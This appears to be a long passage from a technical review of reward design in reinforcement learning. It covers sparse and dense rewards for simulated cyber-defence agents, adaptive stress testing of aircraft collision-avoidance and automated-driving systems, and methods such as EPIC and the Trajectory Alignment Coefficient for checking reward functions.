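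The simpler dense reward is also unlikely to have failed by favouring the wrong policy. When the attacker moves first, restoring the entry host on every step leaves no hosts compromised when the step ends, so the dense return is 0, its maximum. The dense and sparse rewards therefore have the same best policy, and the dense agents failed to learn it. Bates and colleagues warn that dense rewards can bias agents towards worse solutions, but this comparison is better evidence of a failure to learn than of that bias.

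The scale of the rewards is a possible explanation. In a further experiment, Bates and colleagues found that shifting the sparse reward could make learning highly ineffective. In their version of PPO, the policy and the value estimates share a limit on the size of each update, so large errors in the values leave little of the update for improving the policy. With a discount factor of 0.92 and a shift of −1, a network that stays compromised has a value of about −12.5. By the same calculation, a network that stays compromised on all 50 hosts would have a value of −625 under the dense reward. When the researchers gave the policy and the values separate limits and adjusted some other settings, the size of the shift mattered much less. They made these changes only for the sparse rewards, so it isn't clear how the dense rewards would perform on a comparable scale.

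Earlier work by the same group also suggests that the scale of the penalties matters. In *Reward Shaping for Happier Autonomous Cyber Security Agents*, Bates, Mavroudis and Hicks (2023) retrained the winning agent from a public competition, CAGE 2, with altered penalties and scored the results with the competition's original reward. Multiplying or dividing all penalties by ten does not change which policy is best. Yet against an attacker who explored the network thoroughly, dividing them by ten lowered the agent's score over 100 steps from −17.0 to −43.7, while multiplying them by ten gave −17.2. Against an attacker who knew the network and headed straight for its target, neither change made a significant difference.

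Adding a small positive reward for steps without penalties did not significantly improve the score against either attacker, and a curiosity bonus lowered the average score against both. The 2023 study judged the agents only by the competition's reward, so it could not have revealed hidden break-ins. It also showed how much a score can depend on the simulator. After the organisers fixed two bugs, the retrained winner scored about −16.0 against the direct attacker, compared with −13.8 in the competition.

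The 2023 study calls the CAGE 2 penalties sparse, but the 2026 study uses the same reward as its example of a dense one, so even one research group has not used the two labels consistently.

### Measuring risk and reliability

An average can hide rare disasters. Suppose one defender loses 1 host per step in 950 episodes and 11 per step in the other 50, while another always loses 1.5. Both average 1.5, but most organisations would prefer the second. To separate such cases, Bates and colleagues use conditional value at risk, a measure from finance that averages the worst outcomes. If $X$ is the average ground-truth score in an episode and $q$ is its 95th percentile, the measure is

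$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X \ge q]$$

With 1,000 test episodes, the worst-5% score is the average of the 50 worst, which is 11 for the first defender and 1.5 for the second. In Yawning Titan, the two best sparse rewards scored 2.16 and 2.87 on this measure, while both dense rewards scored about 6.5. These scores are close to the averages because the measure is calculated from many episodes of one trained policy. It doesn't capture the risk that training produces a bad policy, which was the larger problem with 50 hosts and alternating turns.

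One measure of training reliability is instability over time. It is calculated from the changes in average reward between consecutive tests during training, $y'_t = y_t - y_{t-1}$, as the spread of the middle half of these changes within a moving window. Using changes keeps steady improvement from counting as instability. The dense rewards scored more than ten times as high as the sparse ones, which Bates and colleagues interpret as much less reliable training. However, multiplying a reward by ten would also multiply this measure by ten, and the dense rewards cover a much wider range, so some of the gap may come from the difference in scale.

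The other measure compares separate training runs. It averages the reward over the last 20% of each run, rescales these averages by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, and takes the spread of the middle half. On this measure, the sparse positive and simpler dense rewards tied at 0.12, and the sparse positive-negative reward had 0.19. If the mean and standard deviation come from the same 25 runs, doubling every difference between the runs' averages would not change the result, so the count of optimal runs is easier to interpret.

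### A more realistic network

Bates and colleagues also tested four of the rewards in MiniCAGE, a faster and corrected version of CAGE 2. It simulates a company network with 13 hosts in three parts, separated by firewalls. The first part contains employees' machines, the second contains enterprise servers, and the third contains an operational server that the company depends on. The attacker starts on an employee's machine, from which the defender can never fully remove it, and takes the shortest route to the operational server. The defender has 145 possible actions.

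The default reward subtracts 0.1 per step for each compromised user host, 1 per step for each compromised enterprise or operational server, and 10 whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server. It also subtracts 1 for restoring any host. The sparse positive reward gives 1 for each step in which no hosts are compromised and the attacker is still in the user part of the network. The combined sparse reward also subtracts 1 when the attacker disrupts the operational server.

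These are the results with PPO, with all counts per 100-step episode:

| Measure | Sparse positive | Sparse positive-negative | Default dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average ground-truth score | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.41 |
| Worst-5% score | 3.11 | 2.93 | 2.02 |
| Disruptions of the operational server | 0.28 | 2.56 | 0.03 |
| Privileged access to the operational server | 0.33 | 3.94 | 8.12 |
| Privileged access to enterprise hosts | 1.31 | 2.72 | 21.80 |
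| Privileged access to user hosts | 20.64 | 22.16 | 4.20 |
| Restorations | 66.3 | 75.2 | 85.6 |
| Average default reward per step | −1.37 | −1.01 | −0.99 |

The sparse positive reward has the best average score, but only by 0.12 of a host, and the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. The default reward does better in the worst 5% of cases, where its agents lose about two hosts per step instead of three. The pattern was the same with DQN. According to the lay summary on the conference page for *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*, the simplest sparse rewards consistently produce agents that are more effective, lower-risk and far more reproducibly trained. In MiniCAGE the claim about risk does not hold, given the worst-case results, and neither does the claim about reproducibility, since the spread between PPO training runs was 0.46 for the sparse positive reward and 0.31 for the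 default.

The default agents' behaviour fits the penalties in their reward. Restoring a user host incurs the same penalty as leaving it compromised for ten steps, so the agents have little reason to restore one, and they used about two thirds of their restorations on enterprise hosts. The attacker often reached the enterprise servers and sometimes gained control of the operational server, but almost never disrupted it. The sparse positive agents used nearly all their restorations on user hosts and confined the attacker to those hosts most of the time.

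They also restored hosts less often overall, even though their reward doesn't penalise restoring. Bates and colleagues present this as evidence that sparse rewards can lead agents to use costly actions sparingly. The results in Yawning Titan were mixed. When the attacker moved first, the sparse positive agents restored a host on every step, more often than either group of dense agents. When the defender moved first, they placed decoys on almost every step and rarely restored a host.

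#### What a compromised host is worth

The ground-truth score doesn't depend on the training reward, but it still involves a judgment about what matters. It counts a receptionist's laptop and the operational server equally, and it doesn't record whether the attacker disrupted the server after taking it over.

Over 100 steps, the sparse positive agents have about 12 fewer host-steps of compromise than the default agents, where one host-step is one host compromised for one step. They also allow 0.25 more disruptions of the operational server, so the default agents do better if one disruption is worse than 48 host-steps. Under the default reward, one disruption carries the same penalty as 100 steps of a compromised user host or 10 steps of a compromised enterprise server. Deciding which agents do better under those weights therefore requires counting the different kinds of host separately.

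A factory whose production line depends on the operational server might reasonably choose the default agents. A company that keeps customer records on its enterprise servers might prefer agents that confine the attacker to user machines. Bates and colleagues consider it untenable to protect the operational server by sacrificing enterprise hosts. This is a judgement about what the network is for, and simulation results can't settle it.

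The default agents have the highest average default reward, and the sparse positive agents score well below them. Bates and colleagues attribute this to the greater risk of disruption, but the published counts don't support that explanation. The sparse positive agents earned about 38 fewer points per episode. Their 0.25 extra disruptions would have lowered their score by only 2.5 points, and their 19 fewer restorations should have raised it by 19. The counts may come from a different selection of agents, or one of the tables may contain an error. Either way, the small differences between these rewards are weak grounds for choosing one of them for a real network.

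### Guidelines from practitioners

Twenty-five specialists from universities, industry and government met online in November 2025 to discuss what makes a good simulator for cyber defence. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Hicks, Bates and colleagues, April 2026) presents the resulting guidelines. It advises designers to keep detailed domain heuristics out of the reward and to prefer sparse rewards tied to the goal, provided the agent can reach the rewarded situations. If the agent struggles to reach them on a large network, designers can start training on a small one and gradually enlarge it.

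The guidelines also recommend recording the reason for each choice in the reward, so that others can see whether the choice reflects an operational need. For testing, they recommend examining which hosts the attacker reaches, how often, and how the defender responds, as well as the returns. They advise against making the attacker and defender take fixed turns where possible, because real ones act at the same time. If a simulator keeps fixed turns, its users should test how much the results depend on the order.

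Hicks and Bates also wrote up the sparse-reward experiments, so their guidelines do not independently confirm the results. The guidelines do show that the advice appeals to people who have built such systems, and some of it would be sensible even if sparse rewards had no advantage. For example, writing down why isolating a host carries a ten-point penalty would make an arbitrary penalty much easier to challenge.

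### Limits outside the simulator

Bates and colleagues do not claim that sparse rewards are always better. Their agents begin each episode with a clean network, in or near the goal state, so they can collect the sparse positive reward from the start, whereas a robot that has to assemble something does not begin near its goal. The researchers also leave open whether potential-based shaping, which would preserve the best policy, is practical when the defender sees only part of the network.

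The ground-truth score needs the true state of every host, during a step and at its end. A simulator has this information, but a security team on a real network does not, because intruders hide and monitoring tools miss things. Bates and colleagues therefore intend the score for designing rewards and testing agents in simulation. The sparse positive reward also needs this information. If a team computed it from real security alerts, an intruder who triggered no alert would leave the reward at its maximum.

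## Learning agents used to test whether a system is safe

In the network simulators, the agent learned to protect a system. Engineers can also train an agent to look for a system's failures, such as an automated car hitting a pedestrian. This agent, the tester, earns reward when the system fails.

A badly designed reward is harder to notice in an agent that tests a system than in one that drives a car. Somebody will probably see the car driving badly, but the tester will find no failures, just as a good tester would if the system were safe.

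### How adaptive stress testing works

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) describes a method for finding the most likely way a system can fail. The tester controls the disturbances around the system, such as gusts of wind or the movements of pedestrians, but not the system itself. A probability model, built from data or expert judgement, gives the probability density $p(x \mid s)$ of each disturbance $x$ in state $s$. Without this model, the tester could cause failures from which we learn little about the system, such as a collision with an oncoming car that swerves into the wrong lane too late for any driver to avoid it.

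The tester's reward is

$$R(s, x) = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run ends in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run ends without one} \\ \log p(x \mid s) & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

$R_E$ is a fixed reward of zero or more. The miss distance $d$ measures how close the run came to failure, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft. If no such measure exists, the designer can use a large fixed penalty instead. The last term penalizes unlikely disturbances more heavily. A disturbance with a probability of 0.9 adds about −0.1 to the reward, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds about −2.3. Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so among runs that end in failure, the most likely one gets the highest total reward. Lee and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 because discounting would distort this sum.

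$R_E$ has to be large enough for a collision to score higher than a harmless run. Suppose the likeliest collision has a total log-probability of −40, while a harmless run has −10 and a miss distance of 5. With $R_E = 0$, the collision scores −40 and the harmless run scores −10 − 5 = −15. The search algorithm in this study returns only the run with the highest total, so it could find the collision and still return the harmless run. Any $R_E$ above 25 would prevent this. Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer (2020), in *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation*, get the same effect by adding a large fixed penalty to every run that ends without a failure.

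### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues tested prototypes of ACAS X, software that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The US Federal Aviation Administration was developing it to replace an older system, TCAS. The tests counted a near mid-air collision as a failure, meaning that two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

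The tester influenced the pilots' actions when they were not following an instruction. It had no access to the software's internal state, so it chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Each seed determined the pilots' next commands, drawn from a statistical model of real air traffic, and the same sequence of seeds always reproduced the same flight. The tester used Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible choices and spends most of its runs on promising branches while still exploring those it has tried less often.

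Lee and colleagues also searched for cases where one system failed and the other did not, by running two simulators side by side and rewarding the difference.

| Search | Starting situations | Near mid-air collisions found |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS X, two aircraft | 100 | in 18 situations |
| ACAS X, three aircraft | 100 | in 25 situations |
| ACAS X fails, TCAS does not | 2,700 | 28, from 10 situations |
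| TCAS fails, ACAS X does not | 2,700 | 39, from 22 situations |

In the two-aircraft test, random simulation produced no near collisions in the same computing time. The tester was choosing disturbances to cause failures, so the 18% is not an estimate of risk. When other researchers simulated about six million random encounters, a later version of ACAS X had a near collision in about 0.017% of them.

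In one informative failure, two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before a pilot responded, so the instruction to climb sent that pilot back towards the other aircraft. In another, three aircraft were all told to climb, because the software coordinates aircraft in pairs. The developers already knew about this fault, so the search had found a real problem without using any information about it.

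Other failures happened only when a pilot flew very oddly, such as by first steering hard against the instruction and then obeying it. Lee and colleagues think some of these are even rarer than their model implied, because the simulator left out the early warnings that make pilots more careful. The simulated sensors also had no noise, so the tester could not have found failures caused by sensor noise.

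Koren and colleagues note that the probability of the most likely failure is an upper limit on the probability of any other failure. It is not a limit on their combined probability. A thousand separate failures, each with a probability of one in a million, have a combined probability of one in a thousand. The search may also settle on a failure that is only the most likely of those nearby.

### Who caused the crash, and how many kinds there are

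In driving tests, the plain reward can lead to failures that are real but not very useful. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, simulated a car approaching a pedestrian crossing, with a tester that controlled how the pedestrians moved and the errors in the car's sensors. The tester often found crashes that the car could not have avoided, and it kept finding the same kind.

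To address the first problem, they used Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that includes minimum safe distances and the braking required when a gap becomes too small. A crash counted as a failure only if the car had broken these rules in more than a chosen share of time steps. For runs without a failure, the penalty was based on the share of time steps in which the car broke the rules, instead of on distance.

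The researchers sampled 1,000 runs from a tester trained on each reward. With the plain reward, the car followed the rules in most of the crashes. In one, a pedestrian walked into the side of the car as it drove past. With the new reward, the car broke the rules at some point in every crash, and in most crashes it did so for more than a quarter of the run. In one, sensor errors led the car to drive straight into a pedestrian who had stepped out in front of it. The new definition of failure explains much of the difference, but the result shows that the tester could find crashes in which the car broke the rules.

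The rules also determine what the tester ignores. Many drivers would slow down if they saw a child chasing a ball near the road, before any rule required it. If a car didn't slow down and crashed, but broke no rule, a tester with this reward would not count the crash.

For the second problem, Corso and colleagues gave the tester a bonus for each new failure, proportional to the average distance between its path and the paths of failures already found. They tried this separately, with two cars and two pedestrians. Each search returned 25 failures:

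| Type of failure | Plain reward | With the bonus for different failures |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian comes too close to the car | 25 | 15 |
| Car comes too close to a pedestrian | 0 | 4 |
| One car comes too close to the other | 0 | 6 |

An engineer who saw only the plain results might conclude that the car fails only when a pedestrian walks into it. Ten failures in the other search may come from faults in the driving software. The study gives one set of counts per reward, so luck may explain part of the difference. The bonus also depends on where people and cars moved, not on why the failure happened, so the search can still earn it when a pedestrian reaches a stopped car by a new route.

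*Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) finds varied failures in another way. It trains a diffusion model, a kind of generative model often used for images, to produce realistic sensor errors that lead to many different failures. The test involved one automated car and one other vehicle at a four-way intersection.

### When the signal fades

A tester can also miss every failure because the reward doesn't guide it to the first one. Suppose a run has ten steps, and at each step the tester chooses either an ordinary disturbance with a probability of 0.9 or a rare one with a probability of 0.1. The car crashes only after ten rare disturbances in a row. A run without a crash has a fixed penalty of 100, and $R_E$ is 0.

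| Rare disturbances | Total reward |
|---|---|
| 0 | −101 |
| 5 | −112 |
| 9 | −121 |
| 10 (crash) | −23 |

The crash earns by far the highest reward, but every step towards it lowers the reward until the last. A tester that begins by choosing the two kinds of disturbance equally often would cause a crash in only about one run in a thousand. From the other runs, it would learn to use fewer rare disturbances, which makes a crash even less likely. A distance term could solve this, but each rare disturbance would have to reduce the final penalty by more than 2.2 points to make up for the reward lost by choosing it.

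*Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) compared three search methods at a simulated pedestrian crossing. In the easy scenario, where the reward included a distance term, all three found collisions quickly. In the medium scenario, the pedestrian started further away and the reward had no distance term. Deep reinforcement learning found no collisions there, but tree search still did. The hard scenario used the same car and starting positions as the medium one, but its time steps were half as long, so a run could have 100 steps instead of 50. Neither method found a collision in the hard scenario.

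The third method, Go-Explore, found collisions in both harder scenarios. It stores situations it has reached, returns to one by repeating the same actions, and explores from there. An engineer who relied on tree search would have found collisions in the same street scene with long time steps but not with short ones. The study does not isolate the effect of the distance term, because the pedestrian's starting position also changed.

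### A distance term that points away from the failure

A distance term helps only if getting closer makes a failure more likely. Suppose a car brakes reliably for any pedestrian it can detect, but cannot detect anyone behind a parked van. The tester, which controls the pedestrian, earns 100 points for a collision and otherwise loses one point for each metre between the car and the pedestrian at their closest. To keep the example simple, the reward has no likelihood term.

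| What the pedestrian does | Closest distance | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Stays on the pavement | 5 m | −5 |
| Walks towards the car in plain view | 1 m | −1 |
| Walks behind the van and stays there | 8 m | −8 |
| Walks behind the van, then steps out | 0 m | 100 |

A tester that starts on the pavement and improves by small changes will learn to walk towards the car in plain view. To discover the collision, it would first have to go behind the van, where its reward drops to −8. Its average reward rises from −5 to −1 during training, so learning appears to be going well, but the trained tester only produces cases where the car stops in time. Although the collision has the highest reward, the low reward behind the van keeps the tester from reaching it. A better measure here would be how much time the car has to brake after the pedestrian becomes visible.

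In *Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) tested an automated car with a learning agent that controlled a vehicle in front of it, a pedestrian and the weather. The agent's reward was the inverse of the distance between the two vehicles, plus a million points for a collision. It caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on a straight route and on a route with a right turn, but significantly fewer on a route with a left turn.

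On both routes with a turn, the tester learned to steer the front vehicle back towards the automated car. This also led to collisions on the right-turn route, but on the left-turn route it brought the vehicles closer without a crash. Random steering choices tended to cancel out on the left-turn route, so the front vehicle went straight on, hit an obstacle at the bend and stopped partly in the lane, where the automated car ran into it.

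*A Risk-Field Enhanced Closed-Loop Digital Twin Framework for Autonomous Driving Safety Validation* (2026) proposes using risk fields to provide dense safety guidance. Risk fields may be more informative than distance, but they would need the same check, because risk values can also be high in situations that the car handles well.

### What it means to find no failure

A search that finds no failure shows only that one method, with one reward and a limited number of runs, did not find one that the simulator could represent and the detector could recognise. Lee and colleagues note that in each of the 82 two-aircraft situations where the search found no near collision, either none was possible from the starting position or the search missed it.

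Random testing can put an upper limit on the failure rate. If 10,000 independent runs in a realistic simulator produce no failures, the rate is probably below 0.03% (the upper end of a 95% interval). This testing can still miss rare failures. At ACAS X's measured rate of about 0.017%, 10,000 random encounters would contain no near collisions about 17% of the time. The same calculation doesn't work for a trained tester, because its runs depend on each other and on its reward. The textbook *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, treats searching for failures and estimating their probability as different techniques.

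The failure detector can also be faulty. Giamattei and colleagues repeated a 2023 comparison in which a trained tester had beaten random testing. The random tests had originally detected collisions only from the distance between objects, which often stayed slightly above zero when vehicles touched, and they recorded no collisions with the vehicle in front on the left-turn route. With the simulator's collision sensors switched on, random testing recorded an average of 9.2 such collisions in four hours, and the trained tester no longer had a significant advantage.

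Repeating the search helps if earlier searches missed the failure by chance. If each search has a 30% chance of finding it, five independent searches have an 83% chance. But five searches with the reward from the van example could all end up in front of the car. It makes more sense to vary the searches, for example by running one without the reward's distance term, one with a bonus for different failures, and one that chooses disturbances at random. On the left-turn route, the random search would have revealed the problem.

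To judge how strongly a search that finds nothing suggests that a system has no faults, an engineer can plant known faults in copies of the system and count how many the search finds. Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 50% chance that the real system has a fault of a certain kind. If the search finds nine out of ten planted faults of that kind, finding nothing in the real system lowers this estimate to about 9%. If it finds only two out of ten, the estimate falls only to 44%. The planted faults have to be about as hard to trigger as the real ones might be. An obvious fault, such as a car having no brakes, would show that the detector works, but not whether the search can find faults that are hard to trigger.

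None of these studies reports planting faults. The three-aircraft search came closest, since it found a problem the developers already knew about. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends two related checks for agents that fail to learn: whether a random policy ever receives a positive reward, and whether a scripted expert can solve the task. For a tester, the scripted expert could be a sequence of disturbances that triggers the planted fault. The reward is wrong if that sequence earns less than a harmless run, and the search is too weak if the sequence earns more but the tester never finds it.

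This would also catch simple coding mistakes. Taken literally, the constants that Koren and Kochenderfer published have the wrong sign, so a run without a collision would earn at least 100,000 points and a collision would earn none. Their testers did find collisions, so the mistake is probably only in the text. The same mistake in the code would have trained the tester to avoid collisions, and the car would have appeared safe.

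## Checking a reward function

A designer can easily catch a reward with the wrong sign without training anything, by describing a good run and a bad one and comparing their total rewards. The same kind of calculation exposes many other faults, so it makes sense to do it before starting a training run.

Training an agent is also an unreliable test of a reward by itself. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) describes two ways it can mislead. A good reward looks bad if the learning algorithm fails to optimise it, and a bad reward looks good if its faults make no difference in the test environment. Suppose people prefer state A to B and B to C, but the reward ranks A first, C second and B last. The agent correctly goes to A. If the way to A is blocked, though, it goes to C, which people like least.

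### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues developed eight checks and applied them to 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving. They studied 10 of these in depth, mostly by writing to the researchers for missing details. A reward that fails any of checks 1 to 4 has a fault, but failing any of checks 5 to 8 is only a warning.

| Check | What to look for | Result for driving rewards |
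|---|---|---|
| 1. Unsafe shaping | Terms that reward a method, with no guarantee that the best policy stays the same | 13 of 19 clearly had shaping terms; none of the 8 studied in depth discussed a guarantee |
| 2. Order of preference | Two runs that people and the reward rank differently | 7 of 9 scored a crash halfway above staying parked |
| 3. Tolerance of risk | The crash rate at which driving and parking score the same | None of 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
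| 4. Loopholes | Bad behaviour in trained policies that raises the reward | None catastrophic; one racing agent stayed in the middle of the track |
| 5. Missing outcomes | Something people care about that has no term | Not counted |
| 6. Redundant terms | One outcome counted twice | Not counted |
| 7. Trial and error | Changes made only to improve an agent's results | All 8 teams that described their process |
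| 8. Incomplete description | No account of the reward, discount factor, step length or how episodes end | 9 of 10 left something out |

One of the nine rewards in checks 2 and 3 came from a racing video game, where crashes hurt nobody. Six of the other eight scored a crash higher than staying parked.

The reward from the 2017 CARLA paper, which has a tiny penalty for collision damage, is easy to check by hand. It gives 1 point per metre of progress and 0.05 for each km/h of added speed. It subtracts 0.00002 for total damage and 2 if the car ends up entirely in the other lane. (Knox's separate paper on specifying rewards prints the damage weight with an extra zero, but this doesn't affect the results.) These are the totals for a one-kilometre trip at 60 km/h:

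| What the car does | Total reward |
|---|---|
| Completes the trip | 1,000 + 3 = 1,003 |
| Crashes halfway, in the other lane | 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 |
| Stays parked | 0 |

The reward fails check 2. Any crash at 60 km/h scores higher than staying parked, however short the drive, because the speed bonus of 3 is larger than the penalties. Completing the trip still scores highest, so the fault doesn't affect a car that can always drive safely. But if the car is sure to crash, for example in thick fog, setting out scores higher than staying parked.

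The lane penalty fails check 1 for the same reason that a penalty for leaving the centre of the lane does. On check 8, the CARLA paper gave no step length, and its first author suspected but wasn't sure that the discount factor was 0.99. If it was, then at ten steps per second, which is usual for this simulator, a crash 30 seconds ahead would count for only about 5% of its penalty.

Comparing runs can also expose faults in a reward term that looks harmless. Knox and colleagues consider a reward for the share of the route completed. Under this reward, a taxi that always stops halfway earns the same on average as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting out, though most passengers would prefer the second taxi.

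### How many crashes a reward allows

A reward function that scores parking above a crash may still score driving above parking when crashes are far too frequent. Suppose a completed trip earns 100, a crash −1,000 and staying parked 0. If a share $q$ of trips ends in a crash, driving earns $100(1 - q) - 1{,}000q$ on average, which is positive when $q$ is below 100/1,100, or one in eleven. A car that crashes on one trip in twelve would therefore earn more by driving than by parking, even though the penalty for a crash is ten times the reward for a completed trip.

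For any reward that ranks parking between success and a crash, the highest crash rate at which driving is no worse than parking is

$$q^* = \frac{G_{\text{trip}} - G_{\text{parked}}}{G_{\text{trip}} - G_{\text{crash}}}$$

where each $G$ is a total reward. Only two of the nine published rewards had this ranking. One was for crossing an intersection, from *Navigating Occluded Intersections with Autonomous Vehicles using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), and the other was for driving through crowds, from *LeTS-Drive* (2019). To convert the crash rate into distance, Knox and colleagues assumed that each crash happens halfway through a trip.

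| Reward | Trip | Parked | Crash | Highest crash rate | Distance per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example, 10 km trips | 100 | 0 | −1,000 | 1 in 11 | 105 km |
| Intersection, 20 m | 0.8 | −1 | −10.1 | 1 in 6 | 0.11 km |
| LeTS-Drive, 40 m | −31.4 | −120 | −2,342 | 1 in 26 | 1.02 km |

(Knox and colleagues print −515.71 for the LeTS-Drive crash, which leaves out the part of the penalty that depends on speed. Their final result of 1.02 km matches the −2,342 given here.)

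By their estimates, even the LeTS-Drive reward would favour letting a car drive if it crashed 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. They assume that being drunk multiplies the risk of a crash by 37. These ratios imply roughly one crash per 2,000 km for the drunk teenager and one per 75,000 km for a sober one. For the invented reward to require the sober teenager's standard on 10 km trips, its crash penalty would have to be about 750,000 instead of 1,000.

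The comparison with people is rough because the human figures cover police-reported crashes over all kinds of driving, while the published tasks cover a few metres in places where crashes are likely. The result also depends on the score for staying parked. In LeTS-Drive, a parked car loses one point per second for 120 seconds, and doubling that time would raise the highest tolerable crash rate from 1 in 26 to 1 in 11. But a 2,000-fold gap is too large for these details to explain.

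Knox and colleagues also suggest expressing every term in money. In the invented example, if a completed trip is worth \$20, a crash costs \$200. For comparison, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing one death at \$11.6 million in 2020.

One objection is that a realistic crash penalty could teach an untrained agent never to move, because its early attempts nearly always end in a crash. Knox and colleagues reply that designers can start from a reasonably good policy, or begin with a small penalty and raise it to its true value during training. The small penalty is a temporary form of shaping, and the designer should still judge the policy by the full penalty.

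### Comparing two rewards directly

A designer who has revised a reward may want to know whether the new version changes the task. Subtracting one reward from the other doesn't answer this, because two rewards can differ on every step and still have the same best policies if one is a shaped or rescaled version of the other. Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance that ignores both kinds of difference, called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It has three steps:

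1. Choose a set of moves on which to compare the rewards. Each move consists of a state, an action and the next state.
2. Convert both rewards to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping.
3. Calculate the correlation $\rho$ between the two standard forms over the chosen moves. The distance is $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$.

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for opposites. The standard form of a reward $R$ is

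$$C(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are states drawn independently from one fixed distribution, and $A$ is an action drawn from another. The formula compares the reward for a move with the average rewards for leaving the two states involved. To see why this removes shaping, let $m$ be the average potential. A shaping term $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ then adds

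$$\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s) + \gamma\big(\gamma m - \Phi(s')\big) - \big(\gamma m - \Phi(s)\big) - \gamma\big(\gamma m - m\big) = 0$$

For example, suppose a robot is either in the hall or at its dock, and earns 1 for every step that ends at the dock. A second reward adds shaping with a potential of 1 at the dock and 0 in the hall. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and both places equally likely, the values are:

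| Move | Plain reward | Shaped reward | Standard form of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall to hall | 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| Hall to dock | 1 | 1.9 | 0.5 |
| Dock to hall | 0 | −1 | −0.5 |
| Dock to dock | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

EPIC doesn't depend on a reward's scale, because multiplying the reward by a positive number multiplies its standard form by the same number, which doesn't affect a correlation.

EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that don't show up in one test environment. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. When the agent always moved as intended, the best route was the same under both rewards, but the EPIC distance between them was 0.27. If the agent sometimes slipped, the best route under one of the rewards was a detour away from the cliff.

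#### The choice of moves

Another experiment used a maze in which the agent had to go around a wall. Gleave and colleagues measured how far several rewards were from the true one, using moves from an agent acting at random, from an expert, and from a mixture of the two. They also designed a reward, called Mirage, to fool the method. It matches the true reward except near a distant spot, where it is higher than at the goal.

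| Reward | Random moves | Expert moves | Mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to values of the true reward | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned from comparisons of runs | 0.069 | 0.100 | 0.057 | −5.6 |
| Learned from an expert's behaviour | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.00005 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

An agent trained on the true reward scored −5.2. The distances predicted the results well for the three learned rewards. But on random or expert moves alone, Mirage appeared closer to the true reward than any of the three, because those moves rarely or never reached the distant spot. The mixture of the two did reach it, because the expert moves took the agent around the wall and the random moves then took it off course.

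Gleave and colleagues proved that the loss from training on the wrong one of two rewards shrinks to zero as the distance between them does, provided the moves used to measure that distance cover those that the best policies make. But at $\gamma = 0.99$, their upper bound on the loss is at least 1,600 times the distance multiplied by the size of the reward, which is too loose to be of much use at moderate distances.

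EPIC also needs a second reward that someone already trusts, which rarely exists outside benchmarks. It is most useful for checking a revision, such as confirming that an added term is potential-based. Two rewards with a distance of zero can still differ in how easy they are to learn from, since shaping and scale can both affect training.

### Comparing a reward with people's rankings

The EARS tests used the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient to compare learned rewards with target rewards. It can also compare a reward with people's rankings of some runs, so the designer doesn't need a trusted reward. For each pair of runs, one checks whether the reward's totals agree with the people's preference. The coefficient is

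$$\frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P + Q + X_0)(P + Q + Y_0)}}$$

where $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order and $Q$ the number in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs that only the reward ranks equally, and $Y_0$ pairs that only the people do. The result can be negative, down to −1 for reversed rankings.

Here are four runs with the CARLA reward, ranked by someone who thinks both crashes are equally bad:

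| Run | Person's rank | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Completes the trip | 1 | 1,003 |
| Stays parked | 2 | 0 |
| Crashes after 500 m | 3 (tied) | 501 |
| Crashes after 900 m | 3 (tied) | 901 |

The completed trip comes first in both rankings, so $P = 3$. The reward puts both crashes above staying parked, so $Q = 2$. Only the person ranks the crashes equally, so $Y_0 = 1$ and $X_0 = 0$. The coefficient is $1/\sqrt{5 \times 6}$, or about 0.18.

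A low score is right for this reward, but the coefficient counts every pair equally, no matter how serious an error on that pair would be. In an example from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, a reward makes only one mistake, ranking a gamble with a 10% chance of a crash above staying parked, and still scores 0.67. A designer should therefore check which pairs are in the wrong order as well as the score.

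Rescaling a reward doesn't change the order of the runs' totals. Potential-based shaping doesn't either if the runs are long enough and start from the same state, but it can change the order, and therefore the score, if they start from different states.

#### Tests with practitioners

In the hungry-thirsty study from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners chose between pairs of rewards, both with and without the coefficient.

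| Information shown | Chose the reward that trained better policies | Workload (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Rewards and coefficient | 93% | 1.96 |
| Rewards, coefficient and a plot of the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

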